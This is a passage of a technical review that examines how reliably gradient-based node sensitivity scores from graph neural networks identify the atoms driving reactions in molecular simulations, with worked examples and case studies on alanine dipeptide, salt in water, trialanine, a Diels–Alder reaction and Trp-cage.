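Projection gives $x_2$ a score of 0.5 even in the model that ignores $x_2$. That score is reasonable for finding which movements in the data go with a change in the output, but wrong for finding which inputs the network uses.

The result also depends strongly on how many directions the projection keeps. Li and colleagues used the projected derivative, with 40 training densities and the ten nearest neighbours, to search for the density of lowest energy. Keeping four directions gave a kinetic energy error of 12 kcal/mol. With five, the error was 23,000 kcal/mol, and only 18 percent of the searches converged. Keeping too few directions, however, could remove an angle that matters to the committor but moves little, such as θ in alanine dipeptide, which twists a peptide bond that stays nearly flat.

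Another remedy is to train on derivatives as well as values. *Revisiting the machine-learning density functional for the one-dimensional Hubbard model* (2026) does this for a model of electrons on a chain, after finding that accurate values did not guarantee accurate derivatives. The exact derivatives are available for that model because they correspond to known potentials, but they are not available for the committor of a real molecule.

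The Kolmogorov functional, which Kang and colleagues minimise to train a committor network, can partly take its place because it penalises large gradients in every direction. For two atoms of equal mass, the three models in the first redundancy table would add 1, 1 and 181 to the sum of squared gradients, whereas the even split (0.5, 0.5) would add only 0.5. If the masses differ, the minimum makes each gradient proportional to the atom's mass. For carbon bonded to hydrogen, the gradients are 12/13 and 1/13, so the output depends on the pair's centre of mass. This makes physical sense because the force between two bonded atoms does not move their centre of mass.

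A network trained in this way should therefore have more meaningful gradients across stiff bonds than one trained only to match target values. Training is never perfect, though, so training several networks from different initial weights is still useful. If they predict equally well but rank two bonded atoms differently, the data do not support ranking one above the other.

### Classifier scores before the softmax

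Classifiers have an additional ambiguity that exists even without redundant inputs. A network with several classes usually computes one unbounded number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits $f_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding the same quantity to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this quantity can be any function of the input. Its gradient is then added to every logit's gradient, although the classifier's predictions stay the same for every input.

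For example, let the logits of two classes be $x_1$ and 0. The gradient of the first logit is (1, 0). Adding $5x_2$ to both logits gives $x_1+5x_2$ and $5x_2$, and the gradient of the first becomes (1, 5). This ranks $x_2$ first, although neither class's probability depends on it. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, a standard image classifier. Adding the same term to every logit strongly distorted attribution maps based on the logits but left those based on the probabilities unchanged.

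Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients in ordinary classifiers often look sensible because the logits also encode an approximate model of what the images in each class look like. To test this, they trained versions of an image classifier in which this model matched the data better or worse. When it matched better, the gradients were better at identifying pixels that could be replaced without loss of accuracy. Classification accuracy was not a guide to gradient quality, since the version with the worst gradients classified 74.9 percent of test images correctly, against 72.2 percent for the version trained to match the data. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

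The difference between two logits does not have this problem, because the added function cancels. The single logit *z* of a committor network does not have it either, because the sigmoid gives a different *q* for every *z*. If two networks give the same *q* for all possible structures and their sigmoids are equally steep, they also give the same *z* and the same gradient of *z*.

The same is true of an ordinary regression output. Adding a function to a predicted energy changes the prediction, and the training error would normally reveal the change. The softmax result is therefore not evidence against gradients in regression, but they can still be unreliable, because a regression network can have arbitrary gradients in directions in which the data never vary. Srinivas and Fleuret also describe a second way to alter gradients that does work for regression. It adds a tiny, rapid ripple, like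 the sine term in the earlier variance example.

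## What does averaging over many graphs change?

A gradient norm describes one node in one graph. An average over thousands of graphs also depends on which graphs are in the sample and whether a node plays the same role in all of them. Either factor can change how the nodes rank, even if the network stays the same.

### Nodes that swap roles

The score identifies each node by its index in the list of atoms. This works for a peptide but not for water molecules, which trade places.

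The sodium chloride simulations of Zhang and colleagues contain 216 water molecules. Suppose that in every snapshot one molecule sits between the ions and has a gradient norm of 2, the same as an ion, while the others have 0.01. Over a long simulation, each molecule spends about the same amount of time between the ions, so its mean gradient norm is (2 + 215 × 0.01)/216, or about 0.02. Water then appears to matter a hundred times less than the ions, although one molecule matters as much as an ion at every moment. In a short simulation, a single molecule might stay between the ions throughout and rank near the top, even though its index is arbitrary.

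The solution is to define a node by its role in each snapshot. Zhang and colleagues follow the most sensitive oxygen atom, whichever molecule it belongs to, and add up the norms of the six most sensitive ones. But when gradients are noisy, the largest of 216 values is well above average even if no water molecule matters. Picking the oxygen closest to the sodium ion avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on the gradient.

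Atoms within one molecule can be interchangeable too. Zhang and colleagues also study a small cation in which a methyl group, a carbon with three hydrogens, moves from one carbon atom to the next. The cation has four equivalent methyl groups, and swapping any two doesn't change the network's output. Suppose the carbon of the moving group has a norm of 3 and the other three methyl carbons each have a norm of 1. If the same group moves in every snapshot, the average scores are 3, 1, 1 and 1. If all four groups move equally often, each carbon averages 1.5 and they tie, although the mechanism is the same.

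Sometimes a restraint in the simulation keeps each atom in the same role. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues simulate a Diels–Alder reaction, in which ethylene joins another molecule through two new bonds. If ethylene flipped over, its two carbons would swap roles. The researchers prevent this by restraining a dihedral angle between the two molecules, to avoid sampling equivalent structures. The restraint also means that each carbon's average score describes a single role.

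### Atoms that come and go

mlcolvar can drop atoms that have no neighbour within the cutoff, and it counts a missing atom's norm as zero. An atom that is present in a quarter of the snapshots, with a norm of 2 each time, therefore scores 0.5. Averaging only over the snapshots that contain it gives 2.

The 0.5 is the output's average response to this atom over the whole sample, and the 2 is its average response over the graphs that contain the atom. Reporting the 2 together with the atom's 25 percent presence keeps both pieces of information. Computing the 2 requires a record of which atoms each graph contains, because discarding zeros would also discard atoms that are present but have a gradient of exactly zero. Such zero gradients can occur in networks that pass on only the smallest incoming message.

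In truncated graphs, mlcolvar's mean norm for the solvent depends on how much irrelevant solvent the graph includes. *Advanced GNNs functionalities*, an mlcolvar tutorial by Trizio, uses a cutoff of 4 Å plus a buffer of 3 Å, so water molecules up to 7 Å from an ion become nodes. At the density of liquid water, a sphere with a radius of 4 Å holds about 9 molecules, and one with a radius of 7 Å holds about 48. If the inner 9 have gradient norms of 0.3 each and the rest have negligible ones, the sum is about 2.7 for either sphere, but the mean falls from 0.3 to 0.06 when the graph includes the outer molecules.

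The sum has the opposite weakness, because many negligible values add up. With a norm of 0.01 each, 216 water molecules have a sum of 2.2, more than an ion with a norm of 2. A sum of 2.7 could also come from one molecule or nine, so it's worth looking at the individual norms, which mlcolvar returns separately. If a snapshot has no solvent in range, its mean is undefined, and so is the average over all snapshots unless the user skips that snapshot.

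### The sample decides the ranking

Even when every node keeps its identity across snapshots, the average depends on how many snapshots come from the transition region and on whether the output is *q* or *z*. For a sigmoid with a steepness of 1, the gradient of *q* is the gradient of *z* multiplied by $q(1-q)$. This factor is 0.25 at $q=0.5$ and about 0.001 at $q=0.001$, so averaging the gradients of *q* weights a snapshot at the transition state about 250 times as heavily as one deep in a stable state.

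In a hypothetical set of ten snapshots, one comes from the transition state and nine come from a stable state with $q=0.001$. The gradient of *z* at atom A has norm 2 in the transition snapshot and 0.5 in each of the others. At atom B, it has norm 1 in all ten.

| | Atom A | Atom B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean norm of the gradient of *z* | 0.65 | 1 | B |
| Mean norm of the gradient of *q* | 0.050 | 0.026 | A |

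Kang and colleagues differentiate *z* and Contreras Arredondo and colleagues differentiate *q*, so they could name different atoms as the most important even if they used the same network and snapshots.

Changing the share of transition snapshots can also reverse the order. The next table gives A's score divided by B's, so A ranks first wherever the value is above 1. The last column uses squared norms, as in the formula for an atom's share of the reaction rate.

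| Share of transition snapshots | Mean norm, *z* | Mean norm, *q* | Mean squared norm, *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.99 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 1.95 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 1.57 | 3.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3.94 |

A ranks first with *z* only if transition snapshots make up more than a third of the sample. With *q*, 0.2 percent is enough, but an ordinary simulation of a rare event may contain a smaller share. The squared norm of *q* hardly depends on the mix of snapshots because squaring increases the weight ratio from 250 to about 63,000.

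Training also determines the gradient of *z* only loosely in the stable states. Trizio, Rossi and Parrinello (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one*, describe the committor as nearly constant there, with significant gradients only in the transition region. For a structure in state A, an output of $z=-7$ gives a *q* of 0.0009 and $z=-10$ gives 0.00005, both close enough to the required 0. No finite *z* gives exactly 0. Kang and colleagues penalise values of *z* beyond a chosen threshold, so the slope of *z* in the stable states partly reflects the penalty. If most snapshots come from these states, the average computed from *z* is largely an average of poorly determined slopes.

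Differentiating *q* avoids this if a sigmoid produces it, because the factor $q(1-q)$ suppresses the slopes in the stable states. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues describe a network that adds up the node values to get *q*, without mentioning a sigmoid. If there is none, the network has to learn a flat output in the stable states, and nothing suppresses small errors in the slope there. A spurious norm of 0.01 in 99 percent of the snapshots adds about as much to a score as a real norm of 1 in the remaining 1 percent.

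### Biased and heated simulations

The published scores come from very different samples. Zhang and colleagues study alanine dipeptide's transition at 300 K, but they score the molecule on the network's training set, 27,281 structures from a simulation at 600 K. If the barrier is 35 kJ/mol high, then at 300 K a structure at the top is about 0.0000008 times as likely as one at the bottom. At 600 K it is about 0.0009 times as likely, so heating makes transition structures about a thousand times more common relative to stable ones.

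Contreras Arredondo and colleagues score their two peptides and the Diels–Alder reaction on short simulations of 2 to 15 nanoseconds, run with an artificial force. Kang and colleagues alternate between training and simulation, adding new structures each time. Their dataset for alanine dipeptide grows from 20,000 structures simulated without an artificial force to 170,000, most of which come from simulations with one. They don't say which of these structures they use for the atom scores.

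An artificial force changes how often each structure appears, but statistical weights can undo this. The weighted score is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j \left\lVert \partial z(\mathcal{G}_j)/\partial \mathbf{x}_i \right\rVert}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = e^{V_j/k_BT}$$

where $V_j$ is the artificial energy added to snapshot *j* and $k_BT$ is the thermal energy, 2.5 kJ/mol at 300 K. Trizio and colleagues use weights of this form in training. They combine two artificial energies, one that makes transition structures more likely and one that evens out the sampling along *z*, and $V_j$ is their sum.

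The score formulas in Zhang et al., Kang et al. and Contreras Arredondo et al. weight every snapshot equally, even though Kang et al. apply weights to the snapshots in their training loss. mlcolvar can calculate training weights from the recorded artificial energy, but its graph sensitivity function doesn't use them. Users can apply them with NumPy's `np.average`, which accepts a list of weights.

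Weighting does not always help. Suppose an artificial force raises the share of transition snapshots from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. In the table above, weighting moves the result from the top row to the bottom row and puts B first for both *z* and *q*. The weighted average correctly describes the molecule at equilibrium, where it is almost always in a stable state. The unweighted average reflects the transition more, but how much more depends on the strength of the force. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues found that the atom scores of a small protein differed between simulations with and without an artificial force, and they advise care with simulations that use one.

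Weighting also reduces the amount of usable data. A snapshot whose artificial energy is 17 kJ/mol higher than another's gets about 1,000 times the weight. If one of 1,000 snapshots has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, that snapshot has half of the total weight in the average. A standard estimate of the effective sample size, $(\sum w_j)^2/\sum w_j^2$, then gives about 4 snapshots instead of 1,000.

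A few snapshots can also dominate an unweighted average. If 1 percent of the snapshots are transition snapshots, they account for 91 percent of atom A's score for *q*. In a sample of 10,000, that is 100 snapshots, which may all come from one crossing of the barrier. To check for this, one can sort an atom's norms and calculate how much of their sum comes from the largest 1 percent.

### Two mechanisms in one ranking

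Transitions between the same two states can follow different routes. Kang and colleagues find two routes through the slowest step when a calcium ion separates from carbonate in water. In the more common one, the ions move apart and a water molecule takes the free place. In the other, both carbonate oxygens stay attached while the calcium temporarily has eight neighbours instead of seven. Averaging over all transition structures merges these two routes.

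A merged ranking may describe neither mechanism. Suppose two routes are equally common and three atoms have the following norms:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Atom B | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Atom C | 1.2 | 1.2 | **1.2** |

Atom C ranks first on average but does not rank first in either route. A chemist who used the average to choose a collective variable would start with C and might miss that atom A drives one route and atom B drives the other.

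If the routes are not known in advance, clustering can find them by grouping similar transition structures. Kang and colleagues compare structures by the node features in the network's last layer and, for sodium chloride, recover the two routes they had identified by counting water molecules. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues cluster the structures with *q* between 0.45 and 0.55. Computing the atom scores separately for each cluster then takes almost no extra work, because the gradients for the individual snapshots already exist.

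### Scores by stage, medians and normalisation

The most direct remedy for a mixed sample is to bin the snapshots by *q* or *z* and compute the scores within each bin. In the example with ten snapshots, A then ranks above B at the transition state (2 versus 1) but below B in the stable state (0.5 versus 1), a change that the single average hides.

Binning also largely removes the difference between *q* and *z*. For *q* between 0.45 and 0.55, the factor $q(1-q)$ varies only from 0.2475 to 0.25, so both outputs give nearly the same ranking. Bins of equal width in *z* work better for following the whole process, because bins of equal width in *q* would put almost everything into the two end bins.

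The network defines the bins, so its errors affect which structures each bin contains. With a less computationally demanding, approximate training method, Trizio and colleagues found that sampling of alanine dipeptide's transition region was not exactly centred on the true transition state. A bin around $q=0.5$ from such a network could contain the wrong structures. Trizio and colleagues suggest one more round of training with the original method for users who need an accurate committor.

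For models that take distances and angles as inputs, mlcolvar can report sensitivities for each labelled state and draw violin plots of their spread over the snapshots. It scales all the scores by the same total, so a user can compare how strongly the output responds in each state. The graph function has no per-state option, but it returns one set of norms per snapshot, so the user can select the snapshots of a bin before averaging.

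Taking the median limits the influence of single snapshots with extreme gradients, but it also hides rare, real effects. In the ten-snapshot example, A's median norm for *z* is 0.5 whether its norm at the transition state is 2 or 200. Medians are therefore safer within a bin than over a whole sample.

Another option is to divide the norms in each graph by their sum before averaging, so that every graph has the same total influence. The factor $q(1-q)$ then cancels, and *q* and *z* give identical scores. If A and B are the only atoms, A gets 2/3 in the transition snapshot and 1/3 in the other nine, for an average of 0.37 against 0.63 for B. However, a snapshot in which the output barely responds to anything now counts as much as one in which it responds strongly. In a sample with few transition snapshots, this puts most of the weight on the stable states, where the gradients are least reliable.

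### How uncertain is the average?

Successive snapshots of a simulation resemble each other, so 10,000 snapshots contain much less information than 10,000 independent ones. If a quantity's correlations decay exponentially over a time $\tau$ and the snapshots are $\Delta t$ apart, the effective number of independent values is roughly $n/(1+2\tau/\Delta t)$. For 10,000 snapshots taken every picosecond and a correlation time of 50 picoseconds, this gives about 99. The standard error of the mean is then about ten times larger than it would be if the snapshots were independent.

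A block bootstrap takes this into account. It has four steps:

1. Cut the simulation into blocks much longer than the correlation time.
2. Draw the same number of blocks at random, allowing repeats.
3. Compute all atom scores from the drawn blocks and rank the atoms.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and count how often each atom outranks another.

Using the same drawn blocks for all atoms is important because a snapshot with a large gradient at one atom often has large gradients at others. The ranking can therefore be more certain than the individual scores.

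Suppose 10,000 snapshots fall into ten blocks, and all 1,000 transition snapshots are in one block because the molecule crossed the barrier only once. The norms of A and B are as before, and the score uses *q*. Drawing individual snapshots would always produce close to 1,000 transition snapshots, so A would rank first almost every time. Drawing blocks misses the crossing with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, and B then ranks first. B ranks first this often because A's lead depends on one event. No resampling method can show what a second crossing would have looked like, so a longer simulation is the better remedy.

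Several independent simulations can each serve as a block. The parallel copies that Contreras Arredondo and colleagues run for the Diels–Alder reaction are not fully independent, because they regularly share information about the artificial force.

The bootstrap treats the network as fixed, so it misses the differences between equally accurate networks. Measuring those differences requires training several networks from different random initial weights and scoring them on the same snapshots. Dividing each network's scores by their sum before comparing them is better than dividing by the largest score, which would set the top atom's score to 1 every time and hide its uncertainty.

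Suppose the difference between atom A's score and atom B's is 0.03, 0.04, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 in five networks. The mean difference is 0.026, with a standard error of 0.010. With only five networks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.055, so the order of the two atoms is still uncertain even though A scores higher in four of the five.

Retraining only the final network can still understate the uncertainty when training and simulation alternate, as they do in Kang and colleagues' work. Each network shapes the artificial force in the next simulation, which affects the data used to train the next network. A full test would repeat the whole cycle from the start, which would take far more computation than training a few extra networks on the final dataset.

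## Does the score find the right atoms in molecular simulations?

In small molecules whose mechanism chemists already know, the node sensitivity score mostly ranks the expected atoms highest. These tests are easier to pass than they look, because the expected atoms are also in the middle of the molecule or make up most of it. For Trp-cage, a small protein, the scores are more even, and there is no known answer to compare the ranking with.

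| System | Study | Nodes | Snapshots scored | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide | Zhang and colleagues | 10 heavy atoms | 27,281 at 600 K | the four atoms of φ |
| Alanine dipeptide | Kang and colleagues | 10 heavy atoms | not stated | atoms related to φ and θ |
| Alanine dipeptide | Contreras Arredondo and colleagues | 10 heavy atoms | 5 ns, artificial force | atoms of φ, then ψ |
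| Salt in water | Zhang and colleagues | 2 ions, 216 oxygens | not stated | ions, then nearest water |
| Trialanine | Contreras Arredondo and colleagues | heavy atoms | 15 ns, artificial force | atoms of three φ angles |
| Diels–Alder reaction | Contreras Arredondo and colleagues | 6 carbons | 2 ns, artificial force | atoms of the two new bonds |
| Trp-cage | Contreras Arredondo and colleagues | 20 Cα atoms | 50 ns, no artificial force | four atoms, by a small margin |

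The networks also differ in what they predict. Kang and colleagues and Contreras Arredondo and colleagues train theirs to predict the committor. Zhang and colleagues train theirs to find the slowest motion in the data, using DeepTICA, which maximises the correlation between the network's output at one moment and its output a fraction of a picosecond later.

### Alanine dipeptide in three studies

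The backbone of alanine dipeptide is CH₃–C1–N1–Cα–C2–N2–CH₃. Oxygens O1 and O2 are bonded to C1 and C2, respectively, and a methyl carbon, Cβ, is bonded to Cα. The angle φ is the twist about the N1–Cα bond, and ψ is the twist about the Cα–C2 bond. The angle θ is commonly defined as the twist about the C1–N1 bond, measured from O1 to Cα.

Each study numbers the atoms differently. In the table, bold numbers mark the four highest-scoring atoms. Kang and colleagues name atoms 3, 4, 5 and 6. Which atoms these are depends on whether the numbering starts at 1, as in the group's 2024 paper, or at 0.

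| Atom | Part of | Zhang and colleagues | Contreras Arredondo and colleagues | Kang and colleagues, from 1 | Kang and colleagues, from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | θ | 3 | 13 | **3** | 2 |
| C1 | φ, θ | **2** | **12** | 2 | 1 |
| N1 | φ, ψ, θ | **4** | **14** | **4** | **3** |
| Cα | φ, ψ, θ | **5** | **16** | **5** | **4** |
| Cβ | none | 6 | 18 | **6** | **5** |
| C2 | φ, ψ | **7** | **0** | 7 | **6** |
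| N2 | ψ | 9 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

In two of the studies, the four highest-ranked atoms are exactly the four atoms of φ. A random ranking of ten atoms would produce this result once in 210 times. The list from Kang and colleagues matches the angles less well. They call their four atoms closely related to φ and θ, but under either numbering the list contains only two atoms of one angle and three of the other. It includes Cβ, which belongs to neither angle, and leaves out C1, which belongs to both.

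Cβ is an understandable choice, because a network can use it in place of C2 without losing accuracy. Both atoms are attached to Cα, and the angle between them hardly changes, so they turn together about the N1–Cα bond. The twist from C1 to Cβ is therefore φ plus a nearly constant amount.

A list of top atoms barely distinguishes the three angles, because φ shares C1, N1 and Cα with θ, and N1, Cα and C2 with ψ. If the four atoms of φ rank highest, the only clue to a second angle is the fifth atom, which would be O1 for θ and N2 for ψ. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues report that ψ is also relevant but don't mention θ.

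The four atoms of φ are also the four most central atoms of the molecule. The total number of bonds separating an atom from the other nine is 18 for Cα, 20 each for N1 and C2, 24 for C1, and at least 26 for every other atom. A drawing of the molecule is therefore enough to find the same top four, without a simulation or a network. The number of neighbours does not explain these atoms' high scores in the two studies with a 1 nm cutoff, but the messages depend on distance, which could still favour atoms that are close to all the others. None of the three papers reports the randomised-weights check.

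### Checking the angles without atom gradients

Zhang and colleagues also tested their network with a sparse linear fit (LASSO), which needs only the network's outputs and not its gradients. They take a list of candidate variables $d_k$ and look for the weights $w_k$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\, d_k(\mathcal{G}_j) - z(\mathcal{G}_j)\Bigr)^2 + \alpha\sum_k |w_k|$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sum is from the network's output. The second penalises every non-zero weight, so variables that add little get a weight of exactly zero. With four dihedral angles as candidates, the result was

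$$z \approx 0.926\,\varphi + 0.06\,\theta - 0.014\,\psi$$

The fourth angle, ω, dropped out. The supplement gives the weights before rescaling as 0.187 for φ, 0.012 for θ and −0.003 for ψ, so the published numbers are each angle's share of the total weight. For this network, φ has by far the largest weight, and θ ranks above ψ.

The same method gave a different result when the candidates were the 45 distances between heavy atoms. The O1–Cβ distance had the largest weight (−0.111), followed by the distances from O1 to the methyl carbon on N2 (−0.091), to Cα (0.025) and to C2 (−0.015). All four distances involve O1, which is not among the four atoms with the highest gradients.

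Both results can be right. When the molecule turns about the N1–Cα bond, O1 swings widely because it is about 2.2 Å from the axis, twice as far as C1. Its distances to other atoms therefore track φ well in the data, so the fit selects them. The gradient instead measures how the output would change if O1 moved and every other atom stayed in place. For the same network, a chemist who asks which atom matters most could get O1 from the fit and N1 or Cα from the gradient.

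The 2024 committor paper by Kang and colleagues provides a check that doesn't depend on interpreting one network. They trained separate networks on different sets of variables and compared the lowest value each reached for the Kolmogorov functional, which is smallest for the true committor. Adding a variable that carries information about the transition lowers this minimum, while adding an irrelevant one hardly changes it. Every set of angles has to include φ, because the network can't distinguish the two stable states without it.

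| Variables | Minimum (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|
| φ | 8.8 |
| φ, ω | 8.2 |
| φ, ψ | 7.6 |
| φ, θ | 3.4 |
| φ, ψ, θ, ω | 2.6 |
| 45 distances | 1.1 |

Adding θ lowers the minimum by 61 percent and adding ψ lowers it by 14 percent. The differences are much larger than the spread between networks with different initial weights, which was at most 0.4. Since the minimum is proportional to the transition rate, a committor built from φ and ψ would give a rate about seven times higher than one built from all the distances.

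By these numbers, θ is the second most important angle, which agrees with the trajectories that Bolhuis and colleagues launched from the barrier. This is evidence against the atom ranking of Contreras Arredondo and colleagues, which points to ψ. The two groups simulate the same transition at the same temperature but use different force fields (the formulas for the forces between atoms), so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, anyone who used that ranking to choose a second variable would have picked ψ, which helps far less than θ.

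θ greatly lowers the variational minimum, but the linear fit gives it only 6 percent of the weight. The fit weights all snapshots equally and mostly has to reproduce the large difference in φ between the stable states. The functional depends almost entirely on the transition region, where small changes in θ determine which stable state the molecule moves toward.

### How geometry sets the scores within one angle

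Even if a network had learned φ and nothing else, the four atoms that define φ would not have equal scores. To see why, consider C1, at one end of the chain of four. It is bonded to N1 at a distance *b*, and the bond angle at N1 is β, so it lies $b\sin\beta$ from the N1–Cα axis. Moving C1 a small distance δ at right angles to the plane of C1, N1 and Cα turns it about the axis by $\delta/(b\sin\beta)$ radians. Moving it within that plane doesn't change φ at all. Therefore

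$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{C1}}}\right\rVert = \frac{1}{b\,\sin\beta}$$

A typical C1–N1 bond is 1.33 Å long with an angle of 122° at N1, so C1 scores 0.89 radians per ångström. The Cα–C2 bond is about 1.52 Å long with an angle of 111° at Cα, so C2 scores 0.70. C1 scores about a quarter higher only because it is closer to the axis.

The two middle atoms score higher still, because moving either one tilts the axis as well as a bond. At φ = 0, near the top of the barrier, the norm is 1.58 for N1 and 1.40 for Cα, if the bond between them is 1.46 Å long. A network that computed exactly φ would give relative sensitivities of 1 for N1, 0.88 for Cα, 0.56 for C1 and 0.45 for C2. A reader of the bar chart might conclude that C2 matters less than half as much as N1, although φ depends on both.

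There is a further constraint on the scores. Shifting the whole molecule by a vector **t** doesn't change the output of a network that uses only relative positions:

$$z(\mathbf{x}_1+\mathbf{t},\dots,\mathbf{x}_N+\mathbf{t}) = z(\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_N) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial z}{\partial\mathbf{x}_i}=0$$

Differentiating the left-hand side with respect to **t** at zero gives the right-hand side. At φ = 0, for instance, the four gradients are all perpendicular to the plane of the atoms, with values of −0.89 for C1, 1.58 for N1, −1.40 for Cα and 0.70 for C2. They sum to zero, apart from rounding.

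As a result, an atom can never be the only one with a nonzero score. In any snapshot, an atom's norm is at most the sum of all the other norms, so when the top atom has a relative sensitivity of 1, the rest must add up to at least 1. Some of the sensitivity further down a ranking only balances the gradients of atoms higher up. If the output depends only on the distance between two atoms, those two always tie. The constraint applies to gradients with respect to positions, so it need not hold for the score of Contreras Arredondo and colleagues if their node vectors are not positions.

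The same geometry can be used to tell φ from θ, but a list of top atoms cannot. Kang and colleagues confirm an earlier finding that θ falls by about as much as φ rises along the set of transition-state structures. The committor is 1/2 everywhere on that set, so near the transition state it must depend on φ + θ rather than on φ alone. The next table gives the gradient norms in radians per ångström, calculated here for a molecule with both angles at zero, a C1–O1 bond length of 1.23 Å and an O1–C1–N1 angle of 123°.

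| Atom | Output is φ | Output is φ + θ |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| C1 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| N1 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| Cα | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| C2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

N1 drops from first to last of the five because the gradients of φ and θ nearly cancel there. All three studies put N1 in their top four, so their rankings look more like the one for φ than the one for φ + θ. For Zhang and colleagues' slowest-motion network, this agrees with the linear fit. For the two committor networks, it could mean that snapshots outside the transition region dominate the average, or that the networks distribute their response differently over the stiff bonds. Scoring only the snapshots with *q* near 1/2 would help distinguish these explanations.

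### Sodium chloride in water

Salt dissolving in water is a harder test because the network has to pick out a few relevant water molecules from 216. Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 snapshots at 550 K and gave the network no information about which molecules were close to the ions. They left out hydrogen atoms after finding that networks with them captured the slow motion less well. The score therefore cannot rank hydrogens, even though water molecules point their hydrogens at the chloride ion.

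Zhang and colleagues found that water contributes to the output and that its contribution changes as the ions separate. If the output depended only on the distance between the ions, the two ions would have equal scores and every oxygen would score zero. Near the transition state, each ion scores higher than any single oxygen, but once the ions are apart, the most sensitive oxygen scores about as high as an ion. The combined score of the six most sensitive oxygens is much higher near the transition state than after separation. Zhang and colleagues interpret this difference as a rearrangement of the water around sodium.

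The positions of these oxygens support that interpretation. Near the transition state, the closest any oxygen gets to the sodium ion is about 0.22 nm. The most sensitive oxygen is on average 0.25 nm away, so it usually belongs to the first layer of water. Only about six of the roughly 36 oxygens within the 0.6 nm cutoff are in that layer, so one picked at random would usually be farther away. The result is somewhat less surprising because the network is designed to give more weight to nearby atoms.

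The linear fit gives the same order, with 0.86 for the distance between the ions, 0.069 for the number of water molecules that bridge them, 0.064 for the number of oxygens around sodium and 0.007 for the number of hydrogens around chloride. The later committor study by Kang and colleagues found transition states with one or two bridging molecules, which point more specifically to how water is involved. The atom scores had shown that nearby water matters, but not that it matters by forming bridges.

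### Trialanine and a Diels–Alder reaction

Trialanine is a chain of three alanine units with a cap at each end. Earlier work had identified its three φ angles as the ones that drive the transition between its two stable states, and Contreras Arredondo and colleagues report that their scores confirm this.

The three φ angles together contain all ten backbone atoms from the carbon of the first cap to the carbon of the last alanine unit. Any ranking that placed the backbone above the oxygens and methyl groups would put these ten on top. The first two ψ angles also contain only these atoms, so the ranking can't show that φ rather than ψ drives the transition.

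The atom numbers in the preprint also don't seem to match the angles. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues give atoms 6, 8, 10 and 16 for the first φ angle. Their list of heavy atoms skips from 10 to 14, which leaves room for three hydrogens, so atom 10 is a methyl carbon. In the usual atom order, the four atoms would be a nitrogen, its Cα, the Cβ and the nitrogen of the next unit, whereas φ should be 4, 6, 8 and 14. The other two angles show the same pattern, and one of the listed numbers, 29, is not a heavy atom. These may be labelling errors. If the numbers come from the highest bars in the chart, the network relies on Cβ where the definition of φ has a backbone carbon, much as in the alanine dipeptide ranking of Kang and colleagues.

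In the Diels–Alder reaction, the score correctly ranked the four carbons that form the two new bonds highest. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues add that the other two carbons are also significant, because the molecule bends there from 180° to 120°. The graph has only these six nodes, so by their account every atom in it is important. A random ranking would put the right four on top one time in 15.

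The training data also make this result more likely. To make the reaction happen often enough, the researchers applied an artificial force along the two distances between the bonding carbons, the same distances that the ranking identifies as important. They acknowledge that what the network learns depends partly on the variables used for this force. This problem affects the alanine dipeptide test less, because there the force acted on the overall similarity to each stable state rather than on φ.

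The committors used for these rankings are approximate. The rates computed from them are 2.9 times the reference value for alanine dipeptide, 1.5 times for trialanine and 4.3 times for the Diels–Alder reaction. Part of the Diels–Alder discrepancy may arise because the reference uses a more accurate quantum-chemical method than the simulation.

### Trp-cage

Trp-cage is a protein of 20 amino acids that folds in about 14 microseconds. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues trained their network on a 208-microsecond simulation in which the protein folds and unfolds several times. Each node is the Cα atom of one amino acid. The folding rate from this network, 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ per picosecond, is within the range of published values, 2.5 to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷.

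The atom scores come from 50 nanoseconds of simulation, 0.4 percent of the folding time. A randomly chosen stretch of that length would have less than a 1 percent chance of containing a folding or unfolding event. If it contains none, the committor stays close to 0 or 1 throughout, and the scores mostly reflect its small slopes within one stable state.

That could explain why the differences between atoms are smaller than in the other molecules. Another possible explanation is that folding involves the whole chain. Scoring the structures near *q* = 1/2, which the researchers had already collected for clustering, would help decide between these explanations.

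Contreras Arredondo and colleagues then computed the sensitivity of the distances between the four highest-scoring atoms and kept the top three. These roughly describe the separation of the chain's ends, the length of the helix and the gap between the two arms of the protein. A plot of the committor against the first two distances shows the folded and unfolded states well separated.

This is a reasonable way to use the score, but the plot is a weak test of it because folding changes most long distances in a protein. An earlier plot of the end-to-end distance and the overall deviation from the folded shape, made without the scores, also shows a clear boundary between the states. Comparing the score-based plot with one of distances between low-scoring atoms would show whether the ranking helped.

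### Has a ranking led to something new?

Agreement with a known mechanism makes it unlikely that a ranking is just noise. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would have revealed the mechanism to someone who didn't know it, because the researchers knew which angles or bonds to look for when they interpreted the scores. None of the studies above reports a prediction from its atom ranking that a later test confirmed. The Trp-cage distances come closest, but they also lack such a test.

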